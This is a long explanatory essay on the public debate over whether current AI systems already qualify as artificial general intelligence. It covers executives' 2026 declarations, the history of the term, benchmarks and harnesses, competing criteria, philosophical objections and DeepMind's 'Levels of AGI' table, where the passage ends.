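# Is Current AI Already General Intelligence? How the Public Argument Is Conducted

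## What people claim when they say AGI has arrived

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system with broad ability at or near the human level, unlike narrow systems, such as chess programs, that do one thing. Researchers have never agreed on how broad the ability has to be or which humans to measure it against, and people who disagree about whether AGI exists have mostly answered those two questions differently. For decades this hardly mattered, because no system came close by any definition. It matters now because large language models, the text-predicting AI models behind ChatGPT and its rivals, can write software, operate a computer and prove theorems. In September 2026, two of the industry's best-known executives told the public that AGI was here.

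### The declarations of September 2026

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI began releasing its GPT-6 Astra model. Greg Brockman, the company's president and co-founder, briefed reporters that day, and different outlets printed different parts of what he said. In *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, Forlini (2026) quoted him as saying it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" and reported that he also thought it reasonable to call Astra the first AGI. He said he had once expected AGI to arrive in a single big moment, but it had come in bits and pieces. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, relays the Washington Post's account, in which he left readers to decide for themselves whether Astra qualified and then added, "I think we're there."

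According to The New Stack's report, which Siegler quotes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Brockman's parting words to reporters were "Welcome to the AGI era." One of them had asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. Brockman answered that the term no longer had contractual consequences (it once did, under an agreement with Microsoft) and now meant something closer to the company's mission, or even a "spiritual concept".

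These remarks make several different claims, most of them weaker than the headlines. Someone who finds it "not unreasonable to feel" that an era has begun is claiming almost nothing about any particular system. Brockman also made a forecast, which Information Age printed in full, that in a couple of years people will look back and place the creation of AGI at about this time, perhaps with this model. Because this forecast is about what people will later agree on, it could come true even if Astra fails every test that anyone now proposes. Only "I think we're there" is a plain assertion, and Brockman offered it as his own view; OpenAI did not make it as a company. Its launch post, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, introduces "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and lists scores on dozens of tests, but does not call the model AGI.

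Brockman had been even less precise in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch and published the day after it. He guessed that either the previous model, Astra, or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI. The interviewer suggested that perhaps AGI should mean a model that keeps learning after its training ends, as opposed to one that writes notes to itself and reads them back. Brockman called AGI a "blurry thing" and treated the mechanism of memory as a detail. He cared more about whether the whole system behaves like something that can learn from its users and adapt to their needs. That is probably the closest he came to a definition, and he gave no test for it.

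His colleagues had given other answers, collected in *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a column on the Chinese technology site Huxiu. About a week before the briefing, Time reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the company was not quite at AGI but would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. Around the same time, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said the company was 80% of the way there.

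Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, hedged much less. "AGI has arrived," he wrote on the social network X on Sunday 6 September, congratulating OpenAI. According to The Free Press Journal, Huang cited four years of rapid progress in OpenAI's models and credited Nvidia's hardware, saying that Astra had trained on more than 100,000 of its Grace Blackwell systems and that 400,000 more Nvidia processors were on the way. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Huang deleted an earlier version of the post that gave the figure as 300,000. These hardware figures are not evidence of what Astra can do, and the post doesn't tell readers how to begin checking the claim. Fortune (2026) reported that Huang had also declared AGI achieved in March, under a podcaster's test of whether an AI could build a billion-dollar company.

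On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns, as The Next Web noted in *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). That is compatible with Huang's claim, since a person can believe that AGI is here and want to go slowly because of it.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of claims made for language models, replied to Huang within hours. He wrote that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". The consultancy Forrester quoted the exchange in a blog post, *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. It agreed that Huang's claim sounded more like marketing than measurement, but it also criticized Marcus. Forrester objected that he had helped develop one published definition of AGI but answered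 Huang with ten requirements from a bet. It said several of these look more like requirements for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks.

Forrester calls this moving the goalposts, meaning changing the criterion for AGI after a system has met the earlier one. People on both sides make this accusation, so the term is worth using strictly. It would apply to Marcus only if Astra had already met the definition he helped to write, and Forrester's complaint about the difficulty of the ten requirements does not establish that. Marcus had also settled on those requirements well before Astra existed. Forrester does show that one careful critic can hold two criteria of quite different difficulty, and that readers need to know which one he is applying.

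Other researchers were sceptical for different reasons. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, also did not think Astra was AGI, but her reason was that no definition is stable enough to judge it by. If she is right, no test can yet show whether a system is AGI, including the kind Walsh expects Astra to fail.

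On 10 September the AGI Society, a researchers' association with its own conference and journal, published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), a review of both executives' statements. It notes that neither man specified a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence, and compares Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed over the years. The observation is fair, and the omission is a little surprising in Brockman's case, because OpenAI has had definitions for years. Its charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which Franzen (2026) quoted alongside Brockman's remarks in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*. Elsewhere the company has spoken of systems that are "generally smarter than humans". None of the accounts of the briefing mentions Brockman measuring Astra against either definition.

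Small changes in the wording of a definition can determine whether a system counts as AGI. Forlini paraphrased OpenAI's definition as a system that can do *all* economically valuable work as well as humans or better. A system that beat people at 60% of such work and failed at the rest would meet the definition in OpenAI's charter but fall well short of Forlini's paraphrase. Johnson raised a similar problem with "generally smarter than humans", which doesn't specify which humans, smarter at what, or with what tools or memory.

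### Where the term came from

The vagueness is old. John McCarthy introduced the phrase "artificial intelligence" for a research meeting at Dartmouth College in 1956, and the target was the whole of human intelligence. By about 2000, according to Huxiu, people were applying the phrase to chess programs and spam filters, and some who still held the original ambition wanted a name of their own. Their field had been through a long slump. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Ben Goertzel, one of the group's leading figures, told Musser that anyone who talked about building real thinking machines had been taken for "a nutcase".

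In 2001 several of these researchers were planning a book and could not agree on a title. They rejected "Real AI" and did not much like "Synthetic Intelligence". Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence" on a mailing list, partly because the abbreviation was easy to say. Pei Wang, Peter Voss and Eliezer Yudkowsky also took part in the discussion. The group settled on the name in 2002. The book came out some years later, and workshops held from 2006 onward spread the term among researchers.

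The term "artificial general intelligence" has two independent origins. Mark Gubrud, a physicist, used it in a 1997 article about automated weapons production and the risks of new technology, to describe a danger he saw coming. Hardly anyone noticed for eight years. Around 2005 Gubrud, then a stranger to the community, joined one of its online discussions and pointed out that he had used the phrase first. Legg's colleagues had come up with it separately as a name for a research programme.

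Neither use required a point at which AGI would count as achieved. A research programme can proceed with only a general direction, and the early AGI researchers did not think the human level was a natural place to stop. They expected machines to pass it, and Goertzel still calls it "an arbitrary point". The lack of a clear threshold became a problem when companies adopted the term. OpenAI used it in the charter it published in 2018 (Huxiu's column gives 2015, the year the company was founded) and later in its contract with Microsoft. The parties to a contract need a way to decide whether an event has happened, and so does anyone who announces one at a press conference, but nobody had designed the term for that purpose.

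The meaning of "AGI" has also drifted. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people now use the term for what he would call superintelligence, or for something else, such as machine consciousness. Musser adds that when programs beat people at chess and Go, the field redrew the line between humans and machines to keep them apart, whereas the leading AI companies have lately been trying to erase it. Musser also points out that AGI arrived several years ago by some of the older definitions.

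### How general, and how good

Much of the confusion clears up when we separate generality, meaning how many kinds of task a system can attempt, from performance, meaning how well it does them. Musser contrasts the pocket calculator with the first large language models. A calculator multiplies ten-digit numbers faster and more reliably than any human but can do nothing outside arithmetic, so its performance is superhuman and it has almost no generality. An early chatbot built on a language model was general, because it would attempt a poem, a translation, a legal question or a sum, but it did many of them badly.

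Suppose someone draws up a list of a hundred kinds of mental task to judge whether a system is AGI. They have to decide how well the system must do each task and how many it must do that well. An early chatbot might make a sensible attempt at nearly all of them, but it would match an ordinary adult on fewer and a leading specialist on far fewer. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about what a system does and still disagree about whether it is AGI, because one requires only a sensible attempt and the other requires specialist performance. DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" framework grades breadth and performance separately for this reason.

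Uneven performance also complicates the question. Researchers speak of a jagged profile, with abilities above the human level in some areas and below it in others. According to Huxiu's summary of DeepMind's March 2026 framework, the best current models exceed most people in mathematics, factual memory and pattern recognition, but trail ordinary people in learning from new experience, keeping track of a long conversation and reading social situations.

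Anyone who wants a single verdict on a jagged profile needs a rule for combining the abilities in it. A hypothetical system at 150% of the human level on nine abilities and 20% on the tenth would average 137%, so it would pass comfortably if the abilities were averaged but fail badly if the weakest one decided. Walsh's remark about the eight-year-old relies on something like the weakest-ability rule, since one trivial failure would be enough for him to reject the claim. Enthusiasts tend to rely on the average, usually without saying so.

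Some objections concern how much experience a system needs to learn, rather than the breadth or quality of its abilities. Joscha Bach, another of the early AGI researchers, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the entire internet to learn what current models know. A model that matched people at everything could still fail Bach's condition if it needed that much data to do so.

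### What a test score measures

Nearly all the evidence in the dispute comes from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems with one another or with people. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, one of its tests of professional work. These two scores alone don't show that Astra's abilities are uneven, because the tasks differ in difficulty and 41% on one test may be a greater achievement than 98% on another. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best systems score too high for it to separate them, and OpenAI describes FrontierMath Tier 4 as saturated after Astra's result.

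Claiming that a system has reached the human level based on its score requires a human baseline, meaning human performance to compare the score with. OpenAI's results tables do not include one. They compare Astra with an earlier OpenAI model and with models from Anthropic and Google, so they can rank AI systems but cannot by themselves show that any of them has reached the human level. Astra also does not always rank first. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of several tests, OpenAI lists Astra at 61.2 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.7. Anyone who calls Astra AGI because of its overall score would have to call Anthropic's model AGI too, perhaps with stronger reason.

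The launch post makes one comparison with humans, on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, counted the actions Astra needed and found that it used fewer than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Greg Kamradt of the foundation described this as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark", a claim limited to ARC-AGI-3, and the foundation said it was not claiming Astra is AGI. Comparing Astra with the fastest testers instead of the median would have been a harder test.

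The last of the basic terms is the harness, the software around a model that gives it memory, tools and a way to act. A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. To play a game or fill in a form, it needs a program that shows it the screen, passes on its commands and keeps a record of what has happened. The design of that program can change a score a lot. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra got 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next. According to Franzen, Nvidia had reported a perfect score on the benchmark's public levels in August, using its own agent architecture. These differences make it unclear whether the candidate for AGI is the model alone or the model with its harness. In the Stratechery interview, Brockman in effect chose the second, since he did not mind whether a system kept its memory inside the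 model or on a scratchpad.

People can also credit one model with another's work. Within days of the September declarations, OpenAI disclosed an AI-generated proof addressing the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The AGI Society pointed out that the proof came from an internal model more capable than Astra, and that Astra formalised and verified it. The result is strong evidence of what OpenAI's systems can do together, but much weaker evidence for Brockman and Huang's statement, which was about Astra.

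### Five criteria

People need a criterion for AGI before they can conclude from a test score that a system has or hasn't reached it. Most of the public argument relies on five criteria. Some people require only open-ended competence, meaning that the system makes a sensible attempt at almost any request. Agüera y Arcas holds on that basis that AGI arrived with the first large language models. Others require a full profile of human abilities, in which the system at least matches an ordinary person on every mental faculty in a list. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage prefer named feats. They set ten demanding and very different tasks, and would take success at eight as strong evidence of generality. François Chollet, who devised the original ARC test, would measure speed of learning, or how little experience a system needs before it can do something new. OpenAI's charter requires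 a system to outperform people at most economically valuable work.

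## The case that current systems already qualify

Open-ended competence is the easiest of the five criteria for a language model to meet, and people who apply it have been announcing AGI since 2023. That year, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford, published *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* in the magazine Noema. They conceded that the chatbots of the time invented court cases and got simple sums wrong, but argued that the models were still general.

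Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compared the models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC was slow and unreliable, but its operators could program it with loops and conditional steps, which earlier calculating machines lacked. Later computers were better, but ENIAC was already general. They expect people to look back on the models of 2023 in the same way. Brockman later made a similar prediction about Astra.

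The analogy slightly overstates the models' generality. Alan Turing gave generality an exact meaning for computers in the 1930s. Given enough time and memory, a universal machine can carry out any computation that any other such machine can. Nobody has a matching result for intelligence, so a model that attempts every task may be unable to do some of them however long it runs. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, doubted that Turing would have extended the idea of universality from computation to intelligence.

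The essay's more direct evidence is that a language model can take on a task nobody planned for. By contrast, engineers built MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, specifically to diagnose bacterial infections, and IBM's Deep Blue specifically to play chess. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig list five respects in which language models are general: topics, kinds of task, media, languages, and the ability to learn a new task from instructions or a few examples. They give special weight to the last, called in-context learning. One of their examples is a made-up word, "equiantonyms", for opposites with the same number of letters. A user can define the word in a sentence and ask for a pair, and "love" and "hate" would be correct.

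Their claim is narrower than the essay's title because it covers only information tasks that humans can do, that a user can pose in ordinary language, and whose results someone can measure. It excludes plumbing and a good deal of office work whose quality is hard to judge. They also describe general intelligence as a scorecard with many dimensions, which makes a plain "already here" slightly odd. Marcus (2023), in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, answered a week later that breathless predictions about AGI were nothing new and still weren't true.

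Agüera y Arcas put the argument more compactly in September 2026, when he told Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it also gains a much broader capacity. Developers train language models to predict the next word, and to do this well for a physics solution, a model needs some physics. Once it has enough knowledge of this kind, people can ask it for anything they can put into words, and it can use other software where it is weak.

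In humans, reasoning can survive the loss of language. Some people with brain damage can no longer speak or understand words but can still do mathematics, play chess or compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no clean division between linguistic and reasoning abilities. His claim is therefore about these systems in particular, and evidence from human psychology can't support it.

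In a 2026 interview with MIT's Poggio Lab, he said that when his team at Google worked on next-word prediction for a phone keyboard in 2015, he did not expect it to lead to general intelligence. He changed his mind after trying LaMDA, an early Google chatbot, in 2021. It was "really dumb" by today's standards, but it could write a short working function that was not in its training data, explain why a joke was funny, and apply a concept the user had just defined. He concluded that the rest was a matter of scale and adjustment. He now finds it "extremely confusing" when researchers deny that the models have general intelligence, though he grants that they lack a proper long-term memory. Giving them more text to work with at once has not fixed this, and they can do worse after a long session in which the user keeps changing direction.

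The argument is close to conclusive if general intelligence requires only a sensible attempt at almost anything, but it settles little under a stricter definition. Ben Goertzel told Musser that Astra does nothing he couldn't do himself, only faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. Matching a leading AI researcher at whatever he uses it for would be a startling success by Agüera y Arcas's criterion, but Goertzel thinks Astra falls short because he is applying a different one.

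### The argument from behaviour

A sceptic can grant all of this and ask why competent behaviour should count as intelligence. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, took up that question in an invited comment in Nature. The four of them work across philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and cognitive science. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

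1. Humans have general intelligence. Some people think nobody has it, and Chen and colleagues set that view aside as too far from what most people are discussing.
2. General intelligence comes in degrees, with no sharp threshold. A child, an average adult and Einstein all have it and a pocket calculator does not, and we can recognise these clear cases without knowing exactly where the boundary lies.
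3. A definition that almost every human fails is a bad definition. General intelligence therefore can't require perfection, mastery of every field, or revolutionary discoveries.
4. We judge that other people are intelligent from how they talk, behave and solve problems. We don't look inside their heads, and no single test decides the matter, but evidence accumulates.
5. We should judge machines in the same way.
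6. Current language models supply at least as much evidence of this kind as we ask of people.

They conclude that insofar as individual humans have general intelligence, current language models have it too.

Erika Johnson, who wrote the University of California's account of the comment, describes three tiers of evidence for the last premise. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation, the level at which a machine might pass Turing's test. The middle tier covers expert performance, such as gold-medal results at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, along with competent creative and practical reasoning. The top tier is revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and colleagues held in February that the best models had reached the lower two tiers, and their argument doesn't require the top one because hardly any humans reach it. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof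 of September arguably belongs in the top tier, though.

The third premise rules out the common objection that a system can't be AGI because it makes mistakes, since people misremember and reason badly too. It also explains why Chen and colleagues are impatient with critics who respond to each new success by predicting failure at something else. Their complaint is fair against critics who raise the standard after a model meets it, but not against those who set a standard in advance and kept to it.

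But the premise only rules out bad definitions, and it doesn't show that "human level" is a good one. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, ask why apes aren't the standard, since they presumably have general intelligence too. They argue that combining strengths and weaknesses into one overall level is arbitrary, because an equally plausible weighting would give a very different result. *Turing cycles*, a short philosophical reply to the Nature comment by Chen and colleagues, also objects that they slide from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term that makes readers think of the androids in films even when a writer has carefully separated it from superintelligence. Someone could accept the conclusion about general intelligence and still find the announcement misleading.

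### "Minimum viable AGI"

About two weeks after the Nature comment, a programmer named Gordon made a less formal version of the case on the forum LessWrong. In *AGI is Here*, he asked what he would have required of AGI in 2018, before OpenAI released GPT-2, and came up with four criteria. The system should be able to do the following: think, including reasoning that is new to it; plan actions nobody has envisioned before; achieve goals, including intermediate goals it sets itself; and adapt flexibly enough to make a meaningful attempt at most things a human can do.

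Gordon thought that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, both released on 5 February, clearly met every criterion except flexibility. For instance, they could not make a peanut butter sandwich. He attributed this to the harness and expected that, with some advances in robotics, the same models could make one using millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). He called the result "minimum viable AGI", meaning it was just general enough to count as AGI.

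Reconstructing an old standard is a decent guard against moving the goalposts, though a standard recalled in 2026 is weaker evidence than one published in 2018. Several of Gordon's readers pointed out that he was judging the models by programming, the work they do best, and that they were much less competent elsewhere. One complained that he gave no examples of the models meeting the criteria. One said that AGI lies on a spectrum, so any threshold is subjective, and Gordon answered that the concept is still useful even if people disagree about its boundaries. Another reader wanted a strict definition, under which any exception makes a system narrow. Readers also raised continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training, which they thought notes and summaries only partly replaced.

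The most practical doubt came from a reader who tried to get a model to extract and reformat sections of books and found that it couldn't follow numbered instructions. He suggested that Gordon had mistaken a model plus a patient, skilled user for an AGI. Gordon admitted that he did "end up bridging gaps a lot" and compared this with supervising a junior engineer. The comparison is reasonable for code, but Gordon also said he gives the model several hundred lines of standing instructions, more than most junior engineers get. He later described the post as an expression of alarm and said he wasn't trying to make a rigorous argument.

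### Look-up tables and other ways to fake it

Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, challenged the inference from behaviour to intelligence. In the comments at Daily Nous, he asked readers to imagine an enormous table that lists a suitable reply to everything a person could type. A machine that simply looked up its replies would handle any typed task, yet nobody would call it intelligent. Only the people who filled in the table were intelligent, so intelligence cannot just mean producing the right output. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* traces the debate back at least to the philosopher Ned Block.

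The usual reply is that no such table could exist. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are 10⁸⁰ possible strings of twenty words, about the number of atoms in the observable universe, and a conversation is much longer than that. Maudlin accepts this but considers it irrelevant because his claim is conceptual. He is right that the table refutes any *definition* of intelligence as behaviour, but it weakens an *inference* from behaviour much less. Chen and colleagues need only say that intelligence is the best explanation of what the models do, and the table is too large to be a competing explanation. A system that fits in a data centre and copes with new problems must be doing something other than looking up stored answers. Maudlin adds that language models prove an unintelligent system with good outputs can be much smaller than the universe, but this assumes that the models are unintelligent,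 which is the point in dispute.

Maudlin's other argument is better. He says that when we infer intelligence from behaviour, we should use all the evidence we have, including how the thing came to exist. A shopper can tell at a glance that an apple was grown, but a glance is no longer enough once the shopper learns that someone has been stocking the shelves with skilful imitations. Similarly, we know that current AI systems were built by engineers and didn't grow up or go to school, and Maudlin says it isn't prejudice to take that into account. He would more readily credit a silicon-based alien with intelligence, since it would presumably have evolved somewhat as we did.

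Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had already replied to a cruder form of this argument. They call a criticism "prescriptive" if it demands that a system be built in a particular way as well as pass the test. If the test isn't good enough, they say, critics should improve it. Maudlin can answer that he is only weighing evidence, but then he needs to explain which behaviour the system's history gives us reason to discount, and by how much.

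Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, argues that engineers optimise language models to produce text that resembles human writing, so it is circular to treat the resemblance as evidence of a mind. This is a strong reason to discount fluent, sympathetic conversation, but a weak reason to discount a working program or a proof that a computer has checked. Salvaggio partly concedes the point about programs when he remarks that code either runs or doesn't, and that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to tell from one that codes. His argument therefore greatly weakens the evidence in the lowest of the Nature comment's tiers, but has much less effect on the problem solving in the middle one.

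Edward Feser, a philosopher in the Thomist tradition, thinks no amount of evidence could help this case. Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, compares the definition in the Nature comment to defining gold as a yellow metal, which would include pyrite. For him, intelligence consists in forming abstract concepts, joining them into propositions and reasoning from one to another. He argues that computers respond only to the physical form of symbols and never to their meaning, so they simulate intelligence as a stage magician simulates magic, and better tricks only make a better simulation. One of his readers asked whether any task requires real intelligence and will therefore always be beyond computers. If such a task exists, Feser's view can be tested; otherwise, it is compatible with every fact about what AI systems can do, and he and Chen disagree about the nature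 of minds more than about whether a machine has broad ability at the human level.

### One black box or two

In a letter to Nature, *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) objects to comparing humans and language models by their outputs, as if both were black boxes. Our concept of intelligence comes from humans, and we have no other explanation for what they do. But developers optimised language models statistically to predict text, and Vannacci thinks this explains the models' behaviour without any mention of understanding. In his view, to establish AGI, someone would have to show that a system's known mechanism cannot fully account for its behaviour.

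No physical system seems able to meet that condition. If neuroscientists explained human behaviour completely in terms of neurons, nobody would conclude that people had never been intelligent. Vannacci could reply that humans are the original example of intelligence and so don't need to pass this test, but then the difference between humans and AI is no longer that we know how AI works.

A simple training objective also doesn't tell us how simple the resulting system is. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) points out that evolution's objectives are as simple as "stay alive" and "reproduce", and these produced human cognition. Leon Bergen, one of the four who wrote the Nature comment, told Erika Johnson that researchers lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged. The fact that developers trained a model to predict text is important, but it doesn't explain how the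 model works, much as knowing that natural selection produced the eye doesn't explain how the eye works.

Vannacci's worry is stronger when it rests on actual differences in how people and models reach the same answer. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus look for such differences in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the long form of another reply in Nature. They first cite a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, even among photographs they had never seen, which hardly shows that pigeons reason abstractly. They then describe a study in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The final ratings often matched. But where the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models tended to give a confident rating,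 even when the uncertainty was explicit in the material.

This is good evidence that matching answers can hide different processes. It is a weaker argument against judging by behaviour, because the researchers found the difference by looking at more behaviour. A defender of the Nature comment can take it as a reason for wider testing. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also played down AI proofs of open problems in mathematics (the Erdős problems) as fast recombination of existing techniques. They wrote before the Navier–Stokes proof, and would need to make the argument again for results of that kind.

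The Nature comment most needs a reason to think that the same evidence means the same thing for people and models, and it doesn't quite have one. When a person passes a bar exam, we infer many abilities that the exam never tested, because in people those abilities tend to occur together. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig acknowledged in 2023 that this inference doesn't carry over to a model whose training was tuned to the exam. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes models that outdo people on advanced mathematics but fail at elementary-school problems, or that answer a question perfectly in one wording and struggle with it in another. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that because we should expect an alien pattern of strengths, bizarre errors don't show that a system lacks general intelligence, but an excellent result on one kind of task is also no evidence of ability on the rest.

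So premise five needs a qualification. It's fair to judge machines by their behaviour, but they have to show more of it than a person would, because each success is weaker evidence of what else they can do. The breadth of current models' abilities provides much of the extra evidence, and the argument is strongest when its defenders cite that breadth rather than any one impressive score.

### Bodies and a shifting definition

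Daniel Story, another commenter at Daily Nous, noticed that the definition seems to change partway through the Nature comment. Chen and colleagues start by defining a generally intelligent system as one that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". Later they dismiss the objection that general intelligence needs a body as human-centred. They say that we would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it talked to us by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limits did not diminish his intelligence. Story objects that the original definition was human-centred too. If controlling a body is among the cognitive tasks that humans do, the alien may well be intelligent and still fail the definition.

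Chen and colleagues could reply in two ways. Because they said "almost all", they can treat motor control as a permitted exception. But it is a large exception, since moving around a cluttered room takes a great deal of processing, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel see no principled reason to leave such abilities out. Alternatively, Chen and colleagues can say, as they do elsewhere in the comment, that they never meant to stipulate a definition. They use humans, aliens and oracles as cases for working out what the concept requires, with human abilities only as a starting point. That answers the charge of inconsistency. It also means that "human-level" in their title describes a level of ability in selected areas, which will mislead readers who take it to mean "can do what people can do".

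Will Conner, also writing at Daily Nous, thought the examples missed why people say general intelligence requires a body. Few of them care whether the body is human, and many are happy to call molluscs intelligent. They think general intelligence involves acting on an environment and adapting to what comes back. Hawking did that all his life, so he is a poor stand-in for a brain in a vat. But current systems come closer to meeting this requirement than the objection suggests. A coding agent acts and adapts in this way when it runs a program, reads the error message and tries something else. Its environment is software, and whether that is enough depends on whether the critic cares about feedback or the physical world.

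### Goals of its own

Many otherwise sympathetic readers had doubts about agency. Chen and colleagues admit that language models don't form independent goals and that even coding agents typically act only when a user sets them a task. But they argue that intelligence doesn't require autonomy, since the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as something that gives accurate answers only when asked, would still be intelligent. They regard autonomy as relevant to moral responsibility instead. The computer-science blog post *By reasonable standards… we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent* accepts most of their case but expresses doubt on this point, because forming goals and acting on them feels like a core part of intelligence.

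A commenter at Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* turned that feeling into an argument. We call a response intelligent only in relation to a goal it serves. A calculator serves its user's goals, so its intelligence is borrowed from the user. A more versatile calculator could give more kinds of response, but somebody else would still choose among them. General intelligence also has to cope with new and open situations in which nobody has specified the task, so a generally intelligent system must be able to work out for itself what is worth doing. On this view, the oracle doesn't support the case for current systems, because people supposed that a god with purposes was behind it and had chosen to wait for questions.

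Another commenter replied that research on the inner workings of language models suggests they can represent goals and plan ahead before answering. Reasoning models set subgoals, keep track of them and go back when they reach a dead end. Researchers have also built experimental agents that generate their own goals. Commercial models seldom do so, largely because companies want predictable products and a chatbot that pursued its own goals would be a safety problem.

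This reply deals with intermediate goals fairly well, since a current agent given a vague instruction has to decide for itself what would count as progress. It doesn't show that a model has any final purpose of its own, and the objector could insist on that. But requiring one is hard to square with the history of the term. Quattrociocchi and colleagues, who count the lack of persistent goals against today's models, cite a 2007 definition by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter that treats intelligence as an agent's ability to *achieve* goals across a broad range of environments. Legg suggested the name "artificial general intelligence", and the definition doesn't require the agent to come up with the goals itself. *Six misconceptions about large language models* treats competence and agency as separate, and criticises people who declare AGI for conflating them. The Nature comment avoids that mistake,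 since it claims competence for current models and disclaims agency. Whether competence without agency deserves to be called AGI depends on whether the term is meant for a capable instrument or for something that acts on its own account.

### Learning from too much text

Children learn words from a few examples, while language models need vast amounts of text. Critics call this low sample efficiency, and some take it as a sign that the models don't grasp patterns at all. Chen and colleagues reply that a slower learner isn't necessarily less capable. They give the example of a chess master who took ten years to reach a level that someone else reached in one.

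Elisa Freschi, a philosopher who commented at Daily Nous, thought this missed the scale of the difference. Two chess players can differ by a factor of ten and still learn in the same way. But the gap between an infant's experience and the billions of words used to train a language model is so large that she thinks the simplest explanation is a difference in kind, with the baby recognising a pattern and the model relying on the sheer quantity of data. Another commenter, David Duffy, agreed about the gap but doubted that it makes the two processes incommensurable.

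The chess master example shows that if two systems can now do the same things, the amount of training each needed doesn't change what they can do. But chess is a single, fixed skill, and a claim to *general* intelligence is partly a claim about skills the system does not have yet. We can't infer how efficiently a model will learn a new task from its very wasteful training by human standards, just as we can't infer how quickly the chess master would learn Go from the ten years he spent on chess. The defenders' best evidence here is in-context learning, which Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had put at the centre of their case. A model that needed much of the internet for its training can still pick up a newly defined word from one sentence.

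## The case that they lack parts of a full human profile

A model that learns a new word from one sentence will usually lose it when the conversation ends, unless the software around it saves it. People who require a full human profile think a gap like this can disqualify a system, however well it does elsewhere. Most work draws on many mental abilities at once. An assistant who can't remember what a client said on Tuesday will fail at jobs most adults can do, no matter how well they write.

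Two groups have developed ways to rate AI systems based on this view. Google DeepMind compares the systems with skilled adults across a wide range of tasks, and a large group of academics and AI researchers scores them on ten separate abilities.

### DeepMind's levels

*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) sets out DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" after reviewing nine earlier definitions. The researchers judge a system only by what it can do, so it doesn't have to be conscious or think like a human. They leave out physical tasks and count abilities that nobody has yet used commercially. But they require a general system to have "metacognitive" abilities, such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help.

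The levels form a grid. One axis grades performance, and the other separates narrow systems from general ones. The ratings date from 2023.

| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
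| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 | None |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None (this would be superintelligence) |

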